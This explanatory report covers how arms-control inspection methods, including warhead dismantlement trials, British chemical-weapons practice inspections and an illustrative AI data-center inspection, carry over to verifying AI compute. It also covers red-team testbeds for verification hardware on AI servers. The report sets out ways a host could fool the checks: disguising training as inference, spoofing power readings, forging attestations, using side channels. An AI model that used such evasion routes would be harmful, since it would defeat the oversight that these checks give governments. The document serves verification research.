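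Weighing everything did not help much either. In the worst case, the weapons going in and the material coming out differed in weight by 800 pounds. That was about 3% of a batch's total weight, but it equaled 93% of the weight of the uranium and plutonium recovered from a batch. A host could have kept most of the bomb material without causing a discrepancy larger than the errors in the test. The agency advised weighing the nuclear material separately, on sensitive scales.

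It also recommended another full rehearsal, with the actual weapons and buildings, before any foreign inspectors arrived. The report remained secret for years, until a freedom-of-information request led the agency to declassify most of it. Von Hippel (1990) then published a summary in *The 1969 ACDA Study on Warhead Development*.

### Why Britain and Norway worked together

FT-34 left a choice between inspectors who learned too much and inspectors who could not tell a bomb from a dummy. Later researchers looked for procedures that avoided both problems. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to check material from weapons without revealing its form. Britain began its own research in 1998, and in 2005 it offered to work with a country that had no nuclear weapons.

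The offer had a political purpose. Des Browne, Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, recalls in his preface to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010) that many governments thought the nuclear powers had lost interest in disarming. Joint research was a way for Britain to show that it took disarmament seriously. Norwegian scientists wanted to know whether a country without nuclear weapons could help build confidence in another state's disarmament.

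The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made this both attractive and difficult. It commits all its members to pursue disarmament but bars nuclear powers from helping others acquire the bomb, so British officials could not simply open a warhead and let Norwegians look. The partners therefore agreed to keep the research unclassified. Hoibraten (2011) explains in a presentation on the collaboration that they began with a single warhead out of many because they considered it the easiest case.

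Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and four Norwegian laboratories took part in the UK–Norway Initiative from 2007. VERTIC, a London nonprofit that specializes in verification, was the independent observer, although it had helped to start the collaboration. Both governments were among its funders, but an American foundation paid for the report that Cliff and his colleagues wrote for VERTIC.

### The 2009 exercise in Norway

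For the main exercise, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs. Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that Torland had invited to check the dismantlement of one bomb. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two countries' paper for that year's treaty review conference, says the swap reduced the risk of spreading weapons knowledge and let each side see the problem from the other's position.

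The British inspectors visited a mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 to learn the layout and agree on what they could do. They returned in June 2009 to follow the mock bomb, which contained cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. Cobalt-60 is a radioactive isotope that gives off gamma rays but cannot fuel a nuclear explosion.

The inspectors' task was to maintain a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that nobody had swapped or removed the bomb's core. Host staff took the measurements and applied the seals under the inspectors' supervision. The procedure went roughly as follows:

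1. Before work began, the teams swept the dismantlement area with hand-held gamma and neutron detectors to check that it held no hidden radioactive material. Shielding that stops one kind of radiation may not stop the other, so using both made hiding something harder.
2. They sealed the inside of the area. From then on they checked every person, tool and container going in or out, except for sealed containers that the host had declared to hold the bomb or its parts.
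3. The host presented the bomb in a closed container, and the information barrier checked whether its gamma rays matched the declaration.
4. Host staff dismantled the bomb in stages over several days. After each stage they presented the core in a different container, which the barrier checked again. Ordinary detectors confirmed that the other containers held nothing radioactive before they left.
5. Each night the core went into a secured store.
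6. At the end the host moved the core to a monitored storage building, and the teams swept the dismantlement area again for anything left behind.

The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors had to make sure the host could not secretly replace one with a copy. They added glitter set in adhesive, which forms a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce. They photographed the pattern and later switched quickly between that photograph and a new one on a screen, so any difference would seem to jump. This worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls. Sealing was also slow, and the inspectors never managed to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction.

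Cameras played a smaller part than they would in a real inspection because the teams only pretended to install them. The teams chose views the host did not mind showing, such as ceilings and any door that nobody was meant to use.

### Host rules and their gaps

This was managed access in practice, with the host controlling what inspectors could bring, see and record. Inspectors sent in short CVs, handed over their phones and watches, and passed through a metal detector. They wrote with the host's pens on numbered notepads, which the host collected and read before they left the secure area. Guards kept them out of marked zones, and sheets covered sensitive equipment. Inspectors could use their own computers only at their own station, in a low-security area.

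Even so, the host lost track of inspectors because it had too few staff to act as both escorts and technical assistants. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, and Norway and the United Kingdom admit that this gave some inspectors the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

The rules also gave the host opportunities to cheat. Staff needed some of the covered tools for the dismantlement, so inspectors could not seal them, and a covered object might have concealed a shielded box for smuggling out the core. The partners did not solve this problem.

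The inspectors nonetheless finished with high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the process as promised, and the host with high confidence that it had kept its secrets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the partners reported no attempt by the host to cheat, although they identified several moments when it could have diverted material or faked a measurement. The exercise therefore has no detection rates to compare with FT-34's.

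A more basic weakness was that the inspectors could not establish that the object was an Odin bomb, which the partners call the initialization problem. The inspectors saw the bomb's outer casing and some partly blacked-out records with serial numbers, but the host had supplied both. A good chain of custody shows only that the object in storage is the one that entered the building. If the host had started with a dummy as good as the fake Hawk warhead, the inspectors would have followed it to storage without knowing it was a dummy.

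### How the information barrier works

The partners designed the barrier to get useful evidence from a warhead without the exposure that X-rays had caused in 1967. A germanium detector records the energies of gamma rays from a closed container. An electronic unit compares them with the declared material and shows a green light for a match or a red light if the material is absent or insufficient. It then deletes the measurements.

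The 2009 prototypes, one built in each country from the same design, could recognize only cobalt-60. By 2015 the partners had a version for plutonium, which they describe in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). It tests the ratio between two isotopes, because weapons-grade plutonium contains a high proportion of plutonium-239 and relatively little plutonium-240. The light is green if

*R* = (amount of plutonium-239) / (amount of plutonium-240) > *T*

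where *T* is a threshold that both sides have agreed on. The exact value of *R* in a warhead may be secret, and the inspector learns only that it lies above *T*. The threshold has to stay fixed, since an inspector who could keep changing it and measuring again would gradually close in on the secret value.

Measurement error can trigger the wrong light when the plutonium's ratio is close to the threshold. The partners tested the device in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and improved its analysis. In 2014 they tested it again on internationally recognized reference samples. This let them estimate how often the light would be wrong in a laboratory, where they knew the right answer. They were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

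Getting both sides to trust the same box was harder. A host could rig it to show a green light whatever was in the container. An inspector could hide a memory chip or transmitter in it to steal the gamma readings, which might reveal the warhead's composition. Each side therefore has reason to distrust anything the other has handled, and the colored light gives them little evidence of whether the box has been tampered with.

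The partners responded by designing the barrier together and building it from ordinary commercial parts in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap out any module and then examine the one removed, which made rigging a module risky if the host could not predict the inspector's choice. After the measurement, inspectors could examine every module except the one that processed the data. The partners also wrote the software in both a high-level programming language and assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions, to see which version would be easier to check.

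In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still described the device as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection. It has grown more complex with each new function, which gives both sides more to check. The teams in 2009 only simulated authentication, the step of establishing that the inspection equipment is genuine and unaltered.

Even a perfectly trustworthy barrier would not solve the initialization problem. A green light could mean that the container holds a warhead or just a lump of weapons-grade plutonium. The partners wanted to add a minimum-mass test to make cheating harder, but the host would then have to declare something about the mass, which it may also consider secret.

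### The 2010 exercise in Britain

In December 2010 the countries returned to their real-life roles, with Norway inspecting and Britain hosting. The exercise took place at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, in a building that was not connected to actual dismantlement but had realistic checkpoints and safety rules. The inspectors only had to get to know a storage building and its containers, then plan how they would seal and measure the containers on a later visit.

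The Norwegian inspectors left without a workable inspection plan. The organizers had told the host to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer information, and the host withheld the building plans. Its vague descriptions led to misunderstandings about what the building was for. Because their movements were restricted, the inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might remove material. The host also refused to discuss how it had built the container, so they could not judge whether a seal would hold or whether the host could fool the radiation detector. Fire and explosives rules cut their time in the building and made it harder to talk to each other.

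This failure is probably more informative than the success in Norway. The same partners still wanted the project to work, but a more realistic site and a more guarded host were enough to stop the inspectors at the planning stage. Unlike the mock laboratory in Norway, which was designed for the exercise, working weapons sites were not built with foreign visitors in mind.

The partners concluded that the two sides should settle procedures and terminology well before an inspection, probably over several visits. Changes to a site's normal routine could take a long time, because safety and security regulators would have to approve them. The partners also suggested that hosts reconsider why particular information is secret. A host could never share a warhead design, for example, but it might share some details of a building's physical security with inspectors and change its security arrangements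 to compensate.

### Trust and confidence

In 2009 the teams became friendlier as the work went on, but the Torland hosts, who had made concessions early on, became firmer when the inspectors kept asking for things outside the original agreement. The inspectors felt growing pressure to deliver what they had agreed to, because other countries would scrutinize their conclusions.

Friendliness can help solve practical problems, but it can also mislead inspectors. King's College London, which studied the question with the partners, distinguishes trust, a belief in the other side's good intentions, from confidence, a judgment based on evidence. The partners warn that people who get to know each other may mistake trust for confidence. An inspector who likes the host may feel surer of the result without better evidence, which may partly explain the high confidence both teams reported in 2009.

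The partners and King's College ran six exercises between 2013 and 2015 with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They varied the technical information and the human relationships, then used questionnaires, interviews and observation to see how the students' assessments changed. They were still analyzing the data when they reported to the 2015 review conference.

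### The four-country follow-on

In December 2011, twelve states without nuclear weapons and the United States sent delegates to a workshop in London. Participants widely agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development. They also discussed a dedicated dismantlement plant, like the one the Americans had recommended after FT-34, but noted that it might be too expensive.

Britain and Norway then joined the United States and Sweden in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2019) places the partnership in the phase of British research that began in 2015. The four countries held a joint exercise called LETTERPRESS at a British air base in 2017. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Norway has shared lessons from both projects with the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification,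 a larger group of countries.

The procedure has been used only for the imaginary agreement between Torland and Luvania, and a real treaty might need a different procedure. The partners caution that equipment developed without a particular treaty in mind may be unusable under one, for example because it takes too long to set up or because the host will not allow it into a sensitive area.

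## Managed access: from British practice inspections to a mock inspection of an AI data center

The Norwegian inspectors of 2010 left without a workable plan because their British host would not tell them enough about its storage building. Twenty years earlier, Britain had let inspectors on a practice inspection into an especially sensitive building at a site where it designed and produced components for nuclear weapons. Those inspectors were looking for chemical weapons, so they could do their job without learning about the nuclear work. Inspectors at an AI data center would find it harder to avoid seeing secrets, because the records that show whether a computer was training a model also contain the weights and customer data that its owner wants to protect.

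### Britain inspects itself

In the late 1980s the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban. The draft provided for challenge inspections, under which a government that suspected another of cheating could ask for an inspection anywhere and at any time, and the other could not refuse. The idea came largely from a British proposal of 1986, according to Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament.

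This worried governments with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, explained in *Inspections on Request* that the request might concern a nuclear missile plant or a military command complex as easily as a chemical works. The host could not plausibly deny that the site existed, even if its existence was secret. The accusing government could also send an observer to watch the inspectors.

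Britain's Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office completed six practice challenge inspections in two years, all at government-owned sites (Hansard, 1990). The first were at ammunition stores. William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, presented interim findings in Geneva in June 1989 and promised trials at more sensitive sites (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Five Hundred and Ninth Plenary Meeting*, 1989). He believed no other country had done such work (Hansard, 1989). The later sites included a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons and the site that made nuclear components.

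The early inspections went badly. Inspectors had to argue for access "inch by inch", and sometimes the building they got into was empty. They became frustrated and more suspicious and demanded more access. Each concession therefore seemed to hurt the host more than it helped.

### Random selective access

The British responded with a procedure called random selective access. At the air force station, the host let the inspectors enter 20% of the storage bunkers they could see, and the inspectors chose which ones. They then waited outside while host staff covered anything sensitive, and checked everyone who went in or out to make sure nobody removed anything. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons.

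The host used the same method at the nuclear component site. It divided the most sensitive building into about forty zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them. It subdivided a few very sensitive zones and offered access to a percentage of the smaller pieces. Staff covered equipment in each zone, but only objects or areas too small to hide anything relevant to chemical weapons. Cooper reports that although one inspector was a nuclear scientist, the team could not work out the building's purpose or how much material it handled.

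This works because the host has to decide where to hide something before it knows where inspectors will look. It also gives the inspectors some control, which seems to have mattered as much for their mood as for their evidence. But Cooper's claim that free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons in any zone is too strong. If a host hid something in one of forty zones, inspectors who entered eight would have a 20% chance of finding it. The method is much better at finding a large stockpile spread over many bunkers, which is the more serious military threat.

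Hosts could also lock papers in safes, log off computers, and switch off instruments that displayed data. X-rays, ultrasound or neutron beams could show whether a munition had a chemical filling without anyone opening it, although the inspectors at the air force station did not yet have portable equipment for this. Cooper also stresses controlling conversation, which he thinks hosts easily overlook.

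Cooper recommends that a host prepare by deciding the smallest part of each missile, aircraft or room that it has to hide. The host can then start with a restrictive offer and allow more access until it reaches that limit. He wants hosts to cooperate, partly because satisfied inspectors leave sooner and a shorter visit exposes less.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop at which John Walker of the Foreign Office described the lessons of the British trials. When a host seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected that it was steering them. Walker advised hosts never to guess at an answer, and to meet the inspectors twice a day to settle problems. He told inspectors to follow audit trails, look for anomalies, and not let the use of equipment dominate the inspection. He also concluded that a host can offer some form of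 access to any building, however sensitive.

That last lesson is encouraging, but the trials tested the host far more than the inspectors. According to Hansard, the aim was to see whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its secrets. Neither Cooper nor Walker describes any hidden contraband or reports how often inspectors found it. The American dismantlement test of 1967 had measured that detection rate, with discouraging results. The British inspectors were also visiting their own government's sites, so they had less reason than a foreign team to press awkward questions.

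### Other trials and the treaty

Other governments soon ran their own trials. The Conference on Disarmament (1990) lists nine reports on trial challenge inspections from six other countries: the Soviet Union, France, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia and the two German states. Several more countries, including India, Egypt and Yugoslavia, reported on national trial inspections. France began with an army ammunition depot that it called "not particularly sensitive" and concluded that it needed more trials. Canada chose a pharmaceutical plant in Quebec, where the host worried about commercial secrets.

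Britain also held practice inspections with Germany. The catalog in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a British and German report from February 1991 on two joint practice inspections, and a British paper from that June on practice inspections at civilian chemical plants. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached a preliminary agreement in August 1990 to try two challenge inspections on each other.

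In July 1990, the United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* gave the negotiators a 25-page analysis of the six practice inspections. A year later, Britain joined the United States, Australia and Japan in a proposal on challenge inspections, according to Hansard (1991). Under the final treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, as *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* explains. The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it can use managed access to limit what inspectors see.

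The treaty's Verification Annex lists measures that a host may use for this purpose, such as removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and "random selective access". The list is nearly the same as the one Cooper published in 1990, so the British trials very likely shaped the rules. Under the annex, a host that limits access must also make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in some other way.

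Despite these rehearsals, no member had requested a real challenge inspection by 2002, five years after the treaty took effect, even though the United States had publicly accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States. Tucker suggests that governments hesitated partly because they wanted to protect their intelligence sources and feared that the accused would demand an inspection in return.

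The trials had also been small, with teams of about ten. The workshop's fictional inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex needed 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that flew there each had only ten spare seats per flight. An inspection under the treaty lasts at most 84 hours, including nights, unless the host agrees to extend it. Inspecting a large data center would strain the same limits on team size and time.

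### An illustrative inspection of an AI data center

This hypothetical inspection uses invented numbers and combines published proposals for AI verification with British practice. A declared data center has 1,250 servers with eight AI chips each, 10,000 chips in total. An agreement forbids large training runs, and the host claims that the site ran only inference for the past 30 days. Inspectors have 84 hours to check this claim.

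The most important work has to happen before the 30 days begin. The two sides count the machines, put network taps on every cable that leaves the building, and install power meters and seals. Each tap then sends the inspectors a stream of hashes. Without these preparations, inspectors who arrived on day 31 would find very little evidence of what the computers had been doing.

The table shows what each step puts at risk and what the host's protection costs the inspectors.

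| Step | Secret at risk | Access limit | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Customer data on screens and papers | Host has 12 hours to log off and tidy up | Anything the host can stop or remove in 12 hours |
| Opening declaration | Chip count, customer names | Only named inspectors see the count, and code numbers replace customers | Who ordered each job, and any outside check of the count |
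| Perimeter and power checks | Network layout, patterns of customer use | Drawings show only cables that leave the building, and meters give 15-minute averages | Traffic between chips, and rapid power swings that could help reveal training |
| Counting and choosing servers | Network layout | Inspectors enter 20% of zones, with cable labels covered | Undeclared machines in the other 80% |
| Reading seals and logs | Weights, customer data | Host staff open cabinets, and inspectors see hashes and seals only | The content and purpose of each job |
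| Recomputation | Weights, customer data | Isolated machines report only "match" or "no match" | The cause of a mismatch, and what the host did with the output |
| Dispute | Customer data in the disputed record | One examiner acceptable to both sides reads it | The inspectors' own judgment of the record |
| Erasure | Weights and customer data left on the checking machines | Host destroys the storage while inspectors watch | Any chance to repeat the analysis later |
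| Exit report | Chip count, network layout | A fixed form, from which the host may strike secrets but not findings | Other governments' ability to judge the evidence |

Twelve hours' notice is enough for a host to replace a training job with an ordinary one, so surprise adds little to the evidence about software. The taps and meters matter more, because they have already recorded the past month. Surprise helps more with physical cheating, because a host may struggle to remove a secret cable or a storeroom of extra servers overnight without guards, cameras or power meters detecting unusual activity.

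In its opening declaration, the host accounts for all its computing time. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The host might declare 5.4 million for inference and 1.8 million for idle time and repairs. It also hands over a list of jobs identified by code number, with a hash for each.

**Perimeter and power checks.** Inspectors walk the outside of the building and match every cable on the drawings to a sealed tap. They then compare the electricity the site drew with the work it declared. Suppose power readings can determine chip use only to within 5% of the site's capacity. That margin is 360,000 chip-hours, or 500 chips running for the whole month. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100 chip, those chips could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations, more than the roughly 3 × 10²³ OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020. Leading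 models now take far more, but a host could use the hidden time to train an existing model further. This margin could therefore be acceptable under an agreement that bans only very large runs, but not under one that bans all training.

**Counting and choosing servers.** Random selective access can work here only if the host reveals the site's capacity, at least to the inspectors. At the British air force station, one advantage of the method was that inspectors never learned how much the site could hold. For an inference-only claim, however, capacity is what inspectors most need to know, because they cannot account for chip-hours without a chip count. The host could divide the halls into 50 zones and declare the number of servers in each. The inspectors would then choose ten zones and count the servers in them. A wrong count in one zone would cast doubt on all the others, but a host that hid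 machines in only one zone would still escape detection four times out of five.

Covering items is also riskier in an AI data center than it was in the British inspections. The British rule was to cover only what was too small to matter, but a cover the size of a suitcase could conceal a server with eight chips. Hosts could reasonably cover labels and cable routes, but they should not cover cabinets.

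The inspectors compare each seal with a photograph taken before day 1, as the British inspectors did with glitter seals in Norway. Some seals will be broken because technicians have to repair failed servers. The host should keep a repair log and the parts it removed so that it can explain each broken seal. The inspectors then check that the hashes run without a gap from day 1 to day 30 and match the host's stored records. If records for part of the month are missing, the inspectors count that time as unexplained.

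For recomputation, both sides contribute to a random number that selects 300 records to re-run, so neither can steer the choice. The re-runs happen inside the host's building on Cankaya's proposed three-cluster arrangement, which neither side can secretly control. The host limits the number of re-runs in advance so that inspectors cannot piece together a secret from many yes-or-no answers.

A match shows that the recorded work was real inference, but not what the host wanted the output for. The host could use the output to train another model in another building. The inspectors could then correctly confirm the inference claim and still miss its contribution to a forbidden training run. Only the text of the agreement can close this gap, by specifying whether inference that produces training material counts as training.

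Suppose that 297 records match and three do not. The sides could dispute the cause, because inspectors would expect three mismatches if the host had falsified 1% of its records, but also if the host were honest and faults made 1% of re-runs fail. To interpret the count, the sides need to know the ordinary fault rate before the inspection starts.

The procedure would move from the least revealing evidence to the most. The clusters would first rerun the three records. If the mismatch persisted, the host would disclose the technical details that affect rounding. If those details didn't explain the mismatch, the agreed examiner would read the record. This follows Cooper's advice that the host decide its final limit beforehand and concede in stages. If the 84 hours ran out before the mismatch was explained, the inspectors would report it as unresolved.

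**Erasure and exit report.** The host wants the checking machines wiped, and the inspectors want to keep anything that might prove a violation. They could compromise by destroying the storage that holds matching records and locking the storage that holds disputed records in an on-site safe sealed by both sides. The exit report would give the number of records that matched, list any broken seals not accounted for in the repair log, and state the largest amount of computing that could have escaped the checks. The inspectors could not truthfully report that the site ran only inference.

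### Which nuclear inspection tools carry over

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs for the United Nations, has worked on similar problems for decades. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses to evaluate national nuclear programs, and assesses whether each could apply to AI and what the technical obstacles would be. The table below covers a smaller group of tools that matter for a site visit. Its judgments are based on the illustrative inspection above and are not Krawec's.

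| Nuclear tool | Counterpart in a data center | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a plant against its declared design | Checking halls, power feeds and cable exits against drawings | Yes, though operators rearrange servers more often than reactors |
| Counting and identifying items | Counting chips and reading serial numbers | Yes |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on taps and cabinets, cameras on doors | Partly, because software can change while every seal stays intact |
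| Balancing nuclear material in, out and in stock | Balancing available chip-hours against declared jobs | Partly, because nobody can go back and measure a chip-hour again |
| Laboratory analysis of material samples | Recomputation of sampled records | Partly, because it covers only work that the host recorded |
| Swabbing surfaces for stray particles | None | No |

The inspection tools that transfer best to AI data centers are those that deal with physical objects. A chip has a location and a serial number, and inspectors can check it again the next day. Chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium, because a uranium plant always loses a little material in its pipes.

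Swabbing does not work at all in an AI data center, which is a serious loss. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and send the cloth to a laboratory, which looks for tiny particles that cleaning missed. A sample like this revealed a secret in the 1967 American test. Chemical inspectors have a similar advantage. An East German paper submitted to the Conference on Disarmament in 1990 discussed using trace analysis to exploit "memory effects" in challenge inspections.

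A chip keeps no such record of its past use. A server that trained a model last month looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. Deleted files may remain on a storage drive for a while, but the host can overwrite or shred the drive. The trained model survives as a file, but the host can copy it to another country and then delete it at home. Unlike moving plutonium out of a plant, copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so there is no shortage for inspectors to find.

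Material accounting works less well for computing time, for the same reason. If a plant's uranium figures do not add up, inspectors can return and weigh the uranium on site. Computing time is gone once the host has used it, so an inspector who doubts a total can only check the old meter readings and logs.

The consequences are worst for undeclared sites, which the chemical treaty's challenge inspections were partly meant to catch. Inspectors who entered a secret chemical plant might find residue in the pipes. At a secret data center, they could count the chips and perhaps obtain electricity bills, but they would probably never learn what the chips had computed. That evidence would be enough if the agreement banned undeclared clusters outright. For AI, it is therefore safer to make failing to declare a large site a violation in itself than to rely on proving what happened inside.

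### Nobody appears to have tried it

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have run a full mock inspection of an AI data center, though the evidence is indirect. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, an August 2026 article by the head of Amodo (writing as tomsmilton), counted fewer than a dozen AI verification projects worldwide and estimated that about 15 engineers worked on them full time. It proposes using British data centers for verification experiments and cites the mock weapons inspections of 1988 to 1990 as a precedent. Someone in such a small field would probably have heard of a public trial at an AI data center and had good reason to mention it. A government could still have held one in secret.

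The proposed sites are the AI Growth Zones, where the British government wants data centers built, and national computing facilities such as the Isambard supercomputer. Amodo has a commercial interest in this work, which the article discloses. The choice of sites is still sensible, for the same reason that Britain began with ammunition stores before it opened its nuclear sites. A public supercomputer has fewer commercial secrets than a leading AI company's data center, and its managers could let a practice team make mistakes there. But inspectors would still need to try a company's site, because success at a public one would be weak evidence that inspections could work there. The British hosts learned how much they could safely show only by moving on to the buildings they most wanted to keep closed.

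## Test sites where verification equipment is attacked on working AI servers

A data center inspection would rely on taps, power meters and attestation that keep working even when the host tries to fool them. Engineers have begun to test such equipment on real AI servers, but on a very small scale. In the summer of 2026, Lucid Computing was setting up a test site in Europe where an outside team would attack its equipment, and Amodo was building a pilot in Sheffield, mainly to get its own equipment working. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a more ambitious test, not yet carried out, in which teams would compete for prizes by breaking mock agreements without getting caught.

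Researchers had not yet settled how to run such tests. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The organizers' list of topics, in *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, included how to evaluate verification against an adversary who evades or spoofs it.

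### Lucid's test site

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a site inside an unnamed, government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. The first configuration adds verification equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, while they continue their normal work. Testing during normal work is useful because real users cause crashes, repairs and odd bursts of activity, any of which might look like cheating.

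Amodo described the site as already operating. In its own announcement, Lucid speaks of starting the project and still invites suggestions for claims to attack, so the trial seems to be under way but at an early stage. The announcement gives targets but no results. Lucid has set an 18-month timeline, which would end around the start of 2028.

The equipment has to support three claims. The table sets each one beside Lucid's published targets and what those targets leave out.

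| Claim | Main evidence | Target | Left out of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the computing runs | An identity built into each server's hardware | Detect an unauthorized move of the chips | How quickly, and how often it may fail |
| How the host uses it | A job list compared with power and network readings | At most 10% error in estimating computation from power; detect network traffic above an agreed limit | Whether a job labeled as inference was really training |
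| Which model is loaded | Attestation from the processors | None specific to this claim | How often a false attestation gets through |

Lucid also promises to fix every vulnerability rated "high" or "critical" that the attackers find. This is sensible, but the promise would be easy to keep if the team of attackers were weak and found few vulnerabilities. None of the targets limits false alarms, although the institute should have plenty of chances to count them during the live workloads.

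### Checking the signals against the job list

The central document is a signed job list, which Lucid calls a Verifiable Job Manifest. Several devices supply evidence to compare with it:

- A control module, a small programmable board, starts up before the rest of the server. It checks the other components' built-in software, gives the server an identity that auditors can tie to a physical location, and signs the power readings.
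- The server's processors and AI chips have secure modes that attest to the software running and the model loaded.
- A programmable network card, together with a device that regulates traffic, restricts what can enter or leave. It records statistics about the traffic but not the contents.

A separate computer inside the cluster, the "Assurance Node", compares all this with the job list, applies the agreed rules and issues a receipt. A hash links each receipt to the one before it, so later deleting or rewriting a receipt would break the chain.

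Suppose the job list shows that a server used a particular model to answer customers' requests for six hours at half its capacity. The attestation should match that model, and the power readings should imply about 24 chip-hours of work. If they imply 40, either the list is false or the estimate is poor. The network statistics may help to determine which, because answering customers produces a steady flow of data in and out of the building, while a training job can run for hours without any.

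A host that wants to hide a job therefore has to make several readings consistent with the same false account. Lucid says that because these layers overlap, it doesn't have to rely on any single trusted component. The red team will have to test that claim, because the control module supplies both the server's identity and the signed power readings, and one successful attack on the module might corrupt both.

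Lucid's first configuration also differs from Cankaya's design in that it never copies or retains the full traffic. Cankaya would have the host store all its traffic so that inspectors can pick records to re-run later. Lucid's approach lowers the host's risk of a leak, but inspectors who doubt a job cannot repeat it. Lucid also plans to build prototypes for recomputation and have them attacked in its partners' clusters.

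The 10% power target sounds strict but might not be strict enough for a large site. In the illustrative inspection of a 10,000-chip data center, a 10% margin could hide 1,000 chips for a month, enough for more than three times the computation that trained GPT-3. Much depends on the kind of error. If each of the site's 1,250 servers had an independent random error of 10%, the errors would mostly cancel and the error in the total would be about

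10% / √1,250 ≈ 0.3%

A cheating host would try to create an error that pushes every estimate the same way, because such errors do not cancel out. Lucid will measure its error against benchmarks for the H100, which mostly tests accuracy when the host is honest. Testing accuracy when the host cheats requires the attacks on the power readings.

### Attackers the builder does not control

Lucid builds and repairs the equipment, while the institute is in charge of the attacks. The institute writes the test plan independently and Lucid does not review it in advance, so the company cannot steer the attackers toward the parts it knows to be strong. The institute also runs the cluster and has physical access to the machines, which puts the attackers in roughly the same position as a cheating host.

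The planned attacks cover several classes:

- tampering with hardware, including the chips that store a server's basic software
- forged attestations
- false power readings
- hidden network routes
- flooding the system with traffic
- side channels, which are unintended signals that leak information

Side channels matter to both parties. They could leak the host's secrets to an inspector, or carry data past the inspector's equipment.

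The two sides agree on a publication protocol before testing begins, and they have committed to publish the results even if the equipment fails. Otherwise, a company selling the equipment would be tempted to announce only the attacks its product withstood and fix the other flaws without disclosing them. The precedent from arms control is discouraging, because the US government kept its 1967 dismantlement test secret for years.

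If attackers fail to defeat the equipment, how much that shows depends on their skill, and a public project may not attract the best ones. Amodo's head, tomsmilton, argues that early development should happen in public but that red-teaming needs people with nation-state-level experience of attack and defense. These people mostly work for governments and rarely publish what they find. An institute in one European country may be able to borrow some of them, but Lucid's announcement refers only to "world class security experts".

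### Amodo's pilot in Sheffield

Amodo's pilot concerns the claim that a group of machines ran only inference. It combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The recomputation uses DiFR, a method that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025 to handle re-runs that do not exactly match the original.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token *i* a probability *pᵢ*, and the software then picks one partly at random. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that reimplements the method, DiFR makes the random part repeatable. The software adds a random number *gᵢ* to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest sum:

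chosen token = the *i* that maximizes log *pᵢ* + *gᵢ*

The random numbers come from a seed that the inspector's machine also has, so an honest re-run should pick the same token nearly every time. Rounding errors can change the choice when two sums are almost equal. A different model changes many of the probabilities, so it should produce far more mismatches. A cheat cannot pass the check with a model that agrees only on the most likely token, because the choice also depends on the other probabilities.

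This approach tolerates small differences, which leaves some room for cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) offers the alternative of simulating the chip's rounding so closely that in principle the inspector could demand an exact match.

Amodo has asked for outside attackers but, unlike Lucid, had not announced any by August. Its head wants the British AI Security Institute to review the pilot and, as a "stretch goal", to try disguising training as inference. He suggests the institute could do this without funding any outside group and publish a paper on the result. The Sheffield pilot would then be a trial much like Lucid's, but until then it mostly tests whether the method works when nobody interferes with it.

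### Wiping a server's memory

One part of Amodo's work, proving that a host has wiped its servers' memory, already has published measurements. Taps and recomputation check the work a host recorded, but the host might keep an undeclared job in a server's memory between checks. If the host has to wipe all its memory periodically, such a job loses its progress unless the host can move the data out and back in. The inspector therefore needs proof that the host wiped everything.

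*Memory Wipes*, by the engineer samdorey, explains how an inspector can check that a machine's memory has been wiped without trusting the host's hardware. The inspector sends a random seed, which the host's machine expands into enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and sets a short deadline for each answer. A host that had discarded some of the numbers to make room for something else would have to recalculate them, which is meant to take longer than the deadline allows.

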